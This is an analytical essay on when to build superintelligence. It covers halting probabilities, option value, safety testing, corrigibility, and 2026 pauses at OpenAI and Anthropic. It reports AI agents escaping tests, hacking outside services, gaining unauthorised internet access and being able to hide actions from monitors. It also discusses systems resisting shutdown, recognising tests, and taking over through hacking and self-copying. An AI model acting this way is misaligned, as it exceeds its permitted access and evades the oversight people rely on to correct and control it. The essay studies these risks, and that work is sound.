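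Even modest concern for future generations changes how long it is best to wait. A commenter asked what would happen if people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the basic model with a 20% starting risk, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch drops to about 6%, while life expectancy falls only from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch in Bostrom's basic table happens at least four years later.

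Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, objected to its starting point. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. He thought the choice of ethical framework already determines the answer and the mathematics adds little. He also complained that Bostrom presented the surgery comparison as correct without saying that it depends on ignoring future people.

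Bostrom replied that he doesn't think this is the correct moral view, but that it could be one part of a more complicated one. He added that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally, and often leave large debts to the next generation. Habryka agreed that people care less about the future than the present, but said this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. He cited rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries as evidence that governments care about people not yet born.

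Habryka has the stronger argument. Bostrom is right that governments often neglect the future, but his model gives no weight to people not yet born, and the commenter's calculation shows that even a modest weight changes the advice. It's still useful to know what follows for people alive today, especially since some of them defend rapid AI development on the grounds that it could save their lives.

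Jan Kulveit, who led the paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that the model ignores much of what living people want, including good lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, and that AI could help people understand the world.

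### One operation for eight billion patients

A surgical patient can refuse the operation, but the paper says nothing about consent, which Häggström calls shockingly elitist. He wants at least a solid majority of humanity to consent. He suspects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Even if they haven't understood their own interests, he thinks imposing a high chance of death on them for that reason would be unacceptable paternalism.

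He also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out. The paper recommends launching soon under many assumptions, but if anyone calls this reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what a particular moral view implies. Kulveit predicted that others would use the paper in much the same way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. On who should decide, Bostrom said an analysis of the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, just as it can help a patient.

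Consent is especially important because people's interests conflict. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and people with miserable lives have less to lose. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. One objection is that the old have already had a full life, so the young should get priority, which would favour a later launch. Bostrom doubts this, since people may be content to die at 80 mainly because of poor health and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. So they valued the time they had left, though this doesn't mean they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more of it.

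The surgery comparison also assumes that a successful operation is good for the patient. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, which would justify almost no risk. A 30% chance that an aligned superintelligence gives most people nothing would matter much less, since the break-even risk in the simplest model would still be 96%.

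Fates worse than death matter much more. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people might align a superintelligence to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone could lead to 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good. If the chance of that is above 49%, launching is worse than never building superintelligence, even with no risk of extinction. With a 3% discount rate, the threshold is 22%. The case for haste therefore depends on a reasonably low A, the expected loss if the system is aligned, as well as a reasonably low risk of misalignment.

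### Longer lives without superintelligence

Superintelligence might not be the only way to save people who are now dying. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, but they reject the idea that the only choices are now or never. In their view, rushing wouldn't save the people who would die during a delay, because a superintelligence built in a hurry would kill them too. Meanwhile, doctors can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from AI systems that work only on medicine. People who die before a cure arrives could have their brains preserved, in the hope that later technology can revive them. Yudkowsky adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

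This is a good answer for anyone who shares his view that a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. It's weaker for someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20%, because a delay could then lead to many deaths that an early launch would have prevented. The false dichotomy charge also applies mainly to Bostrom's simplest model, since his other models are all about how long to wait.

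But the alternatives matter even at lower risks. For someone who will die before a safer launch, brain preservation is a better bet than an early launch if it is more likely to work than the early launch is to go well. If the risk of catastrophe is 90%, preservation needs more than a 10% chance of working. If the risk is 20%, it needs more than an 80% chance, which few people would claim for it today.

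Bostrom agrees that progress in brain preservation or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thinks there is a decent chance that preservation methods have been good enough for decades, but almost nobody uses them, and he expects the social obstacles to remain. He is more hopeful that people would accept longevity medicine. Progress there has been slow, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as a further reason to pause as late as possible.

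Bostrom's paper shows that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than they now face over ten. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter complained that he models safety progress in eight scenarios but treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case, though Bostrom says it could delay the best launch date considerably. The complaint seems justified, because unless the chance of such medicine is close to zero, the main tables make waiting look worse than it is.

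In his reply, Bostrom added that people alive today face a growing risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a general breakdown of order, any of which could be devastating even if humanity later recovered. But if people could somehow become safe as individuals and as a civilisation, he thinks it would be in their own interest to approach AI much more slowly and cautiously.

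## How the number of chances to halt changes the risk

Any plan to wait for a safer launch assumes that someone will halt. People may well miss the best chance to do so, and how much that matters depends on how many later chances they get.

Suppose there are N chances to halt before the threshold, and people use each one with probability q, regardless of what happened at the others. They miss all of them with probability (1 − q)^N, so the probability that they use at least one is

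1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is 0.2, a single chance gives a 20% probability of a halt. Two chances give 36%, five give 67% and ten give 89%. The probability rises even if people are no wiser at the tenth chance than at the first, because they only have to get it right once.

Layered safety relies on the same arithmetic. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) applies it to alignment techniques. If a misaligned system must defeat every technique to cause a catastrophe, and the techniques fail independently, the probability of catastrophe is one technique's failure rate multiplied by itself N times, which soon gets close to zero. (The essay prints the formula with the success rate where the failure rate should be, but the reasoning is clear.)

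In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do a similar calculation for humanity's survival as a whole. They see four main ways to survive. Extremely powerful AI could be too hard to build, people could ban it, its goals could give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any system that had such a reason. If each has a 50% chance of working once the ones before it have failed, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

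### Chances that fail together

The condition "once the ones before it have failed" matters because people who have ignored four warnings are probably less likely than average to act on a fifth.

Suppose that in half of all possible worlds, people are willing to halt and use each chance with probability 0.4, while in the other half they never would. If nobody knows which kind of world this is, a single chance still gives a 20% probability of a halt. But five chances give 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵), or about 46%, and no number of chances gives more than 50%.

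| Number of chances | Probability of a halt if chances are independent | Probability of a halt if half of worlds are never willing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | Just under 50% |

In the second case, every missed chance is also evidence that people will miss the next one. After five misses, the probability that this is an unwilling world has risen from 50% to 93%, and the probability that people will use the sixth chance is only about 3%, compared with 20% if the chances were independent.

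So adding chances is sometimes the wrong thing to work on. With five chances already, a sixth raises the probability of a halt from 46% to 48%, whereas increasing the share of willing worlds from 50% to 60% raises it to 55%. But with only one chance, a second adds 12 percentage points, while the same increase in willingness adds four.

Safety techniques can also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that every alignment technique has conditions in which it may not work, so a defence with several layers depends on how far those conditions overlap. The methods that AI companies are known to use aren't independent, and they would tend to fail all at once in some fairly foreseeable situations. *The solution to alignment is many not one* concedes that a powerful enough misaligned system might break every defence simultaneously, but replies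 that the system wouldn't know exactly which defences people had prepared. That helps only while people can keep those defences secret from a system that may be helping to build them.

The formula also counts a halt as a success even if it later collapses. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would protect humanity for thousands of years, and they note that none of the technologies people have abandoned after an accident sets a precedent for that. If a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. Five independent chances to halt would then give a 24% probability of a halt that lasts 20 years, compared with a 67% probability that one begins. People might get further chances after a collapse, but they might also restart closer to the threshold than they were when they stopped.

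### What sets the number of chances

The natural places to stop are between training runs, so developers have few chances to halt when each run adds a lot of capability. If one run takes AI from clearly harmless to past the threshold, there is nowhere to stop in between, however slowly developers work.

Speed matters because people need time to react. Suppose the threshold is three years away, a new generation of models arrives every six months, and governments need a year to notice a warning, decide what to do, and act. Governments then get only three chances to halt over six generations, so the probability of a halt is 49% if q is 0.2. Now suppose AI speeds up its own development, so that the same six generations arrive within a year. Governments get only one chance, and the probability falls to 20%. If they were prepared to act within two months, they would get all six chances, and the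 probability would be 74%.

This is a good argument for preparing to halt before agreeing to halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think governments currently lack the political will for a halt, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt" by building an off switch. They argue that people who doubt AI will escape control should support this too, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They admit that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian purposes. They compare four strategies and rate only the one that leads to a halt as low-risk for loss of control, but they still give it a medium risk of bad lock-in.

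People disagree about how many steps remain. MIRI argues that nothing stops AI at the human level, so developers might not have long at that level to assess the situation. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say their best guess is that AI improves suddenly at certain points, but that their argument doesn't depend on this guess. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book doesn't settle, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

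Even a slow approach gives people no chance to halt if they have no reason to think anything is wrong. Cappelen and colleagues think AI accidents are one of the likelier ways to get a ban. Small accidents are more probable, but people tend to ignore them. An accident big enough to change everyone's mind is less likely and might be too big to recover from. For an accident to lead to a ban, it also has to be obvious that AI caused it and that developers couldn't have prevented it with a minor fix. Nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island made it much harder to build reactors. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution roughly seven million, and nobody has banned cars or the devices that pollute. So an accident might raise q a lot or hardly at all.

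Near the threshold, q could also fall. The more deeply people build AI into their work, private lives and the economy, the more they would lose by stopping. Cappelen and colleagues worry that this creates points of no return well before any system could resist being stopped.

### How many actors must agree

A worldwide halt needs several governments or companies to stop at about the same time. If each of k actors agrees with probability 0.8, independently of the others, then q = 0.8^k. Here is what that does to a halt with one chance and with five:

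| Actors who must agree | Probability of a halt with one chance | Probability of a halt with five chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | More than 99% |
| 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 86% |
| 10 | 11% | 43% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% |

Repeated chances can make up for a handful of reluctant actors, but not for 20. The real figures could be better, because actors' decisions aren't independent. A government that refuses to stop alone may stop if its rivals do. The figures could also be worse if one holdout refuses every time.

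The number of actors will probably grow. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year. If the trend continues for five years, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400. Barnett and Scher also warn that the spread of models that can help with AI research would bring more developers to the frontier and make a coordinated pause harder.

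Two leading states' willingness to stop depends partly on whether they think they can win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A mutual pause is easier to sustain if the winner's advantage is small or if neither side is sure that anyone can build superintelligence. When both are sure, and neither is averse enough to catastrophe, the frontrunner becomes confident and the laggard desperate, and they race.

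A warning can therefore make a halt more likely or less likely. A model that does something spectacular shows that the threshold is close, but also that the race is winnable. A model that badly escapes its developers' control is more likely to encourage a pause, because it leads each side to see catastrophe as worse. Someone who expects q to rise automatically as the danger gets closer should say what kind of evidence will raise it.

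People also don't know N, because nobody can see the threshold in advance, and Scher and colleagues want conservative limits for that reason. This uncertainty lowers the probability of a halt even if the average number of chances stays the same. Suppose that after each missed chance there is a 20% probability that the next step crosses the threshold. There are then five chances on average, but there could be one or ten. With q at 0.2, the probability of a halt is 56%, compared with 67% if there are always exactly five chances. Long runs of chances don't make up for short ones, because an eighth or ninth chance adds less to the probability of a halt than a second or third.

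### Why an open choice has value

A chance to halt can be valuable even to people who would probably go ahead. Economists worked out why in the 1970s by studying projects that cause irreversible losses. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued for more caution about activities that do irreversible environmental damage when the costs are uncertain. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a planned motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

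The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that people can clear now, clear later or keep. Its value is still unknown. Keeping it for good is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something precious and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the odds are even and clearing it immediately is worth 200 (both assumptions are made up). If people had to choose now between clearing the forest and keeping it forever, they would clear it, because keeping it is worth only 190 on average. But if they can wait until they know, they will keep a precious forest and clear an ordinary one, which is worth (320 + 140) / 2 = 230 on average. The chance to wait is therefore worth 230 - 200 = 30.

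The same reasoning applies to superintelligence if building it is irreversible. Let B be the value of building it, which is uncertain, and let not building be worth 0. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in a form that gives the option value here as

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is what people can expect if they learn B and then decide. The second is what they can expect if they decide now. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always make the choice they would have made anyway.

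Option value is zero, though, if people learn nothing while they wait or if nothing they could learn would change their decision. Fisher makes the reverse point that information has value only if people are still free to act on it. For example, a test result that arrives after a launch has no option value for that launch.

The formula also leaves out what happens during the wait. The OECD notes that global warming involves irreversible losses on both sides, since both the money spent on prevention and the climate are hard to recover. Waiting to build superintelligence also involves irreversible losses, because people die in the meantime. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that uncertainty favours the flexible choice in more cases than economists had generally recognised, but not in all. For example, it may not favour flexibility when people are very unwilling to accept less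 now in exchange for more later.

Option value may also matter less than the basic values in the calculation. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica's tropical forests in which uncertainty justified saving more forest, but deciding how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world made a much bigger difference. Likewise, two people who put the loss from extinction at 1,000 and at a billion will disagree about AI even if both understand option value well.

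### How many tests are enough

Suppose a successful superintelligence is worth +100, a catastrophe −1,000 and not building 0, and there is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe. Building it without testing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, so nobody should do it. A perfect test would let people build only the safe systems, which would be worth 0.8 × 100 = +80, the most that any amount of testing could add.

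Now take an imperfect test that catches 90% of unsafe systems but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If people build only when the system passes, the project is worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 72 − 20 = +52.

If failing any test ends the project, adding a second test whose errors are independent of the first's raises the value to 64.8 − 2 = +62.8. Adding a third lowers it to 58.3 − 0.2 = +58.1.

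The third test does harm because the first two have already rejected most of the unsafe systems. Among systems that pass both, about one in 325 is unsafe, and the remaining expected loss from catastrophe is 2. The third test reduces that loss by 1.8 but wrongly rejects a tenth of the safe systems, which adds a loss of 6.5.

That can't happen if the decision-maker is allowed to overrule an alarm. With these values, it's right to build whenever the probability that the system is unsafe is below one in 11. After two passes and one failure, that probability is 2.7%, so it's right to build, and building is worth about +70 on average. After one pass and two failures, the probability is 69%, so it's right to stop. The best rule is therefore to build if the system passes at least two of the three tests.

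| Number of tests | Value if any failure ends the project | Value if the decision-maker can overrule an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +52.0 | +52.0 |
| 2 | +62.8 | +62.8 |
| 3 | +58.1 | +72.2 |

With one or two tests, the right to overrule makes no difference, because a single alarm is always reason enough to stop.

The right to overrule a failed test is useful only if the person in charge uses it well. Suppose there are two tests, and that person builds regardless of the results with probability v, perhaps because a rival is close behind. If v is above 34%, the project is worth less than nothing. A strict rule that any failed test ends the project avoids this but gives up some value, which may be a good trade where executives face enormous pressure to launch.

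Repeated testing can also raise the risk if developers can resubmit an unsafe system unchanged until it passes. A test that catches the system 90% of the time has a 41% chance of letting it through within five attempts, because probabilities multiply across attempts to launch just as they do across chances to halt.

This example subtracts nothing for running a test. If each test delayed the benefits enough to subtract 10 points, the second would barely be worth running and the third wouldn't be.

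The most doubtful assumption is that the tests miss different systems. Suppose every unsafe system that passes the first test also passes the second, for instance because it can tell when people are testing it. The second test then catches no additional unsafe systems, and if any failed test ends the project, the value falls from +52 to +44.8.

Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar goes wrong when people hope to learn alignment by trial and error. On their book's website, they accept that people may get plenty of time to experiment on weak systems. But they say that AIs weak enough to study safely differ in many critical ways from the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return, and that researchers would have to deal with all the differences in advance. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects such a difference because a system that could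 confidently take over has an incentive to turn on people, and a system that couldn't mostly doesn't. He found it obvious that testing one is very different from testing the other, but said his opponent seemed to think this less than 60% likely, and he didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

One reply is that each generation only has to be a little smarter than the last, so developers can use an aligned model to watch and train its successor. If that works at every step, the outcome doesn't depend on any single leap, which seems like an advantage of small steps. But the successes before the threshold are weaker evidence than they look if the earlier systems all behaved well because they couldn't win.

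### The checkpoints argument

Some people conclude from the number of chances that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. They grant that superintelligence might be possible and might have terrible goals, but say that people would have to make one bad decision after another before it could do much harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy ran automatically, so it would have a reason to preserve them. When an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about AI causing human extinction in 2016, he wondered whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mostly because of what people might do with it.)

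Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set this reasoning out as a formal argument. Its premises are that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass through several checkpoints, and that people could intervene at each one. The checkpoints are:

- building the system at all
- giving up control of the resources it needs
- automating the whole economy
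- giving it access to weapons of mass destruction
- failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Only the first of their five checkpoints comes before superintelligence, and they find the other four unpromising. A system that surpassed people at planning, persuasion and hacking could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. If it had become part of the power grid and the banking system, turning it off might also seriously damage society.

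The first checkpoint is better, but it works only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and will then cooperate to prevent it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both conditions. Abilities can appear unexpectedly in large models, tools for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations, and companies have a financial reason to play down the risk. They also point out that no leading lab joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter.

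In the formula, the mistake is to treat the five checkpoints as independent. Suppose people have a 20% chance of halting at the first checkpoint and a 50% chance at each of the others. Catastrophe requires all five to fail, so if the checkpoints were independent, the chance of preventing it would be 95%. But the four later checkpoints could all fail for the same reason, that the system is far more capable than its opponents. If there is only a 30% chance that the system is weak enough for them to work at all, the chance of preventing catastrophe is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 43%.

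However, the criticism slightly oversimplifies the order of events. Governments could give control of weapons to AI systems well short of superintelligence, and companies could use such systems to automate much of the economy. Decisions about those systems would be real chances to halt, because people could still reverse them. A less automated world would also be harder for the first dangerous system to take over, though probably not hard enough to stop a superintelligence that had time to plan. So the later checkpoints have some value if people reach them early. They don't show that catastrophe is unlikely. Strictly speaking, neither does the argument, whose conclusion is only that people would be able to intervene.

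### Whether building it ends the chances

The checkpoints argument is about a hostile system. An aligned one might stop when the people in charge told it to, in which case building a safe superintelligence wouldn't end the chances to halt.

Whether a system would let people stop it depends on its goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a system's objective favours staying in operation only if a policy that keeps it running has a higher expected value than one that accepts interruption. This is often true, since a stopped system can't do its job. But the job might already be finished, another system might be able to take over, or the objective might put a high value on authorised interruption. Even a system that prefers to continue would resist only if it also had a policy of resisting and some way to carry it out.

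An objective that favours keeping people in charge can still close off some of their choices. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) studies a small model of a robot designed to preserve human power. The robot decides whether to enable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. It keeps the pause button working, but enables the destroy button only under certain conditions. It probably favours pausing for its option value, since it can go back to helping people after a pause but not after being destroyed. A superintelligence built to protect people's options might similarly prevent them from getting rid of it permanently.

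A corrigible superintelligence therefore still leaves people some chances to halt, but only because it lets them, whereas before the threshold they are strong enough to stop AI themselves. If its corrigibility is flawed or wears off, they may find out when they first try to stop it.

Fewer people would also control each chance to halt. Dickens's dilemma depends on a corrigible system obeying whoever controls it, but that obedience could also make a halt easier. In the example above, ten actors who each agreed with probability 0.8 had only an 11% chance of halting at any one attempt. An owner whose superintelligence could stop everyone else's projects would need only their own agreement, so the chance would be 80%. Building superintelligence could therefore make a halt much more likely at any one attempt. But the same owner would decide every time, so if they didn't want to stop, a hundred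 chances would be no better than one, as in the unwilling worlds.

Even an owner who is willing in principle to halt may keep putting it off. Cappelen and colleagues argue that controllable AI has no stable resting point. As long as powerful systems remain safe, they argue, developers will try to make them more powerful, and may accept slightly less control in return for a large gain in ability. Under the formula, the risk of disaster then accumulates over time. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, independently of other years, the chance that it fails within a thousand years is 63%.

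That figure holds only if the annual risk stays constant. If better safety methods reduced it by a tenth every year, starting from 0.1%, the total risk over all future time would be about 1%. Safety could still fall behind at times, but a corrigible system lets people pause when that happens, as long as the new system is the one they are worried about and the old one still obeys.

If an aligned system ended every chance to halt, people would lose option value, which here is the value of being able to stop the system. If they could be certain that its course was the best one, that option would be worth nothing, because they would never want to use it. The option is valuable to the extent that they might be wrong about the system, its owners or their own values.

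Keeping the chances to halt open could moderately reduce A, the expected loss under an aligned system. In the earlier made-up example, A was 0.30, and half of that came from lasting tyranny or moral error that people survive. Suppose a corrigible system gave people five independent chances to correct such a mistake, each with a 20% probability of success. That half would shrink from 0.15 to about 0.05, and A would fall to 0.20. If half of possible worlds were never willing to correct the mistake, but the average probability per chance were still 20%, A would fall only to 0.23. It would fall even less if most of the loss came from tyranny, because the tyrant would control whether to halt the system.

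## What developers and governments have done with their chances to halt

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of its work at least twice. These pauses are the best evidence so far about q, the probability that people use a chance to halt, and about whether a developer that stops once will stop again. No government has yet halted AI development, and no group of companies has stopped together.

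### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out that its own agents had probably done it only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

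OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume as it became safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI had meanwhile received a second warning, from early tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach "Critical", a danger level in OpenAI's own safety rules.

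OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

The company also made small halts more automatic. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity by default, without anyone having to win an argument for stopping. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the activity being monitored.

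These measures didn't prevent a second incident. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that agents reached the live internet during the exercise. OpenAI had therefore ended its first pause with serious weaknesses still in place.

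In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving a release falls short of a halt because the developer still has the model and can use it to build the next one.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in which a model misbehaved online while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing it.

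In mid-August, Anthropic was still insisting that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, so Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI's pause as a split between the two companies. But at the end of the month, Anthropic revealed that it had also slowed down, pausing some training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune.

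The pause covered Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and gave the company time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models run code. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

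No incident prompted Anthropic's next pause. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the announcement in which Amodei says Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

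| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Hacking by its agents; early warnings about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
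| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised access to real systems | Some higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A research model's access to the internet | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after a test of its defences |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinite as of late September | Nothing by late September |
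| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Still under way in early December |

### How much the companies gave up

In every case, the company itself decided to stop and set the conditions for starting again. OpenAI told the White House it would delay Astra, but it did so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

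The pauses were also partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during its delay and will make up some of the lost time, as Amodei acknowledged in a note described in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Even a complete six-week stop would offset only part of AI's recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At double speed, the 46 weeks left in a year after a six-week stop would bring as much progress as 92 weeks used to, or 77% more than a full year at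 the old speed.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a pause happened. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. He believes the company postponed something, because it had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But he points out that Anthropic still released one model on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more in November.

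METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out a pilot review inside OpenAI. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

The companies say the pauses hurt them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. According to UA.News, Reed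 Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slower pace could suit the companies financially because each more capable model costs more to build.

If short pauses cost so little, they are weak evidence about what a company would do when stopping meant losing the race.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026, months before the summer incidents, it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others carried on. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

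Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, since halting alone can leave the field to less careful rivals. But when Anthropic is level with its rivals, the new policy no longer commits it to halting. The commitment would have been hardest to keep then, because a developer without a comfortable lead has more to lose by pausing and is more likely to be rushing.

Anthropic paused twice later that year despite the policy change, so a company may halt without having promised to. OpenAI's experience suggests that rules written in advance are still useful. Its safety framework had defined a "Critical" level before Astra existed, which gave staff something definite to test for and made the result hard to ignore. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at that level. It judged its new safeguards good enough and released the model that month with its strongest hacking abilities restricted. The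 rule led to more precautions and delayed the release, but didn't prevent it.

Amodei has since made a much vaguer promise. He still considers pausing or stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that it can be built safely. He wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". The promise includes no test, and nobody outside the company decides when it applies.

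### Calls to slow down together

Many people have asked for more than voluntary pauses by single companies. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title became the usual name for a deliberate slowdown.

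On 19 August, with parts of the work at both companies on hold, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake. Siegler called the comparison imperfect because there was no formal agreement to slow down.

The companies' leaders took up the idea in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators in.

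Ten days later, in the middle of OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic launched a new model. The launch shows how much the companies' schedules could differ from their statements, although it broke no promise, since the essay hadn't set a date for slowing down.

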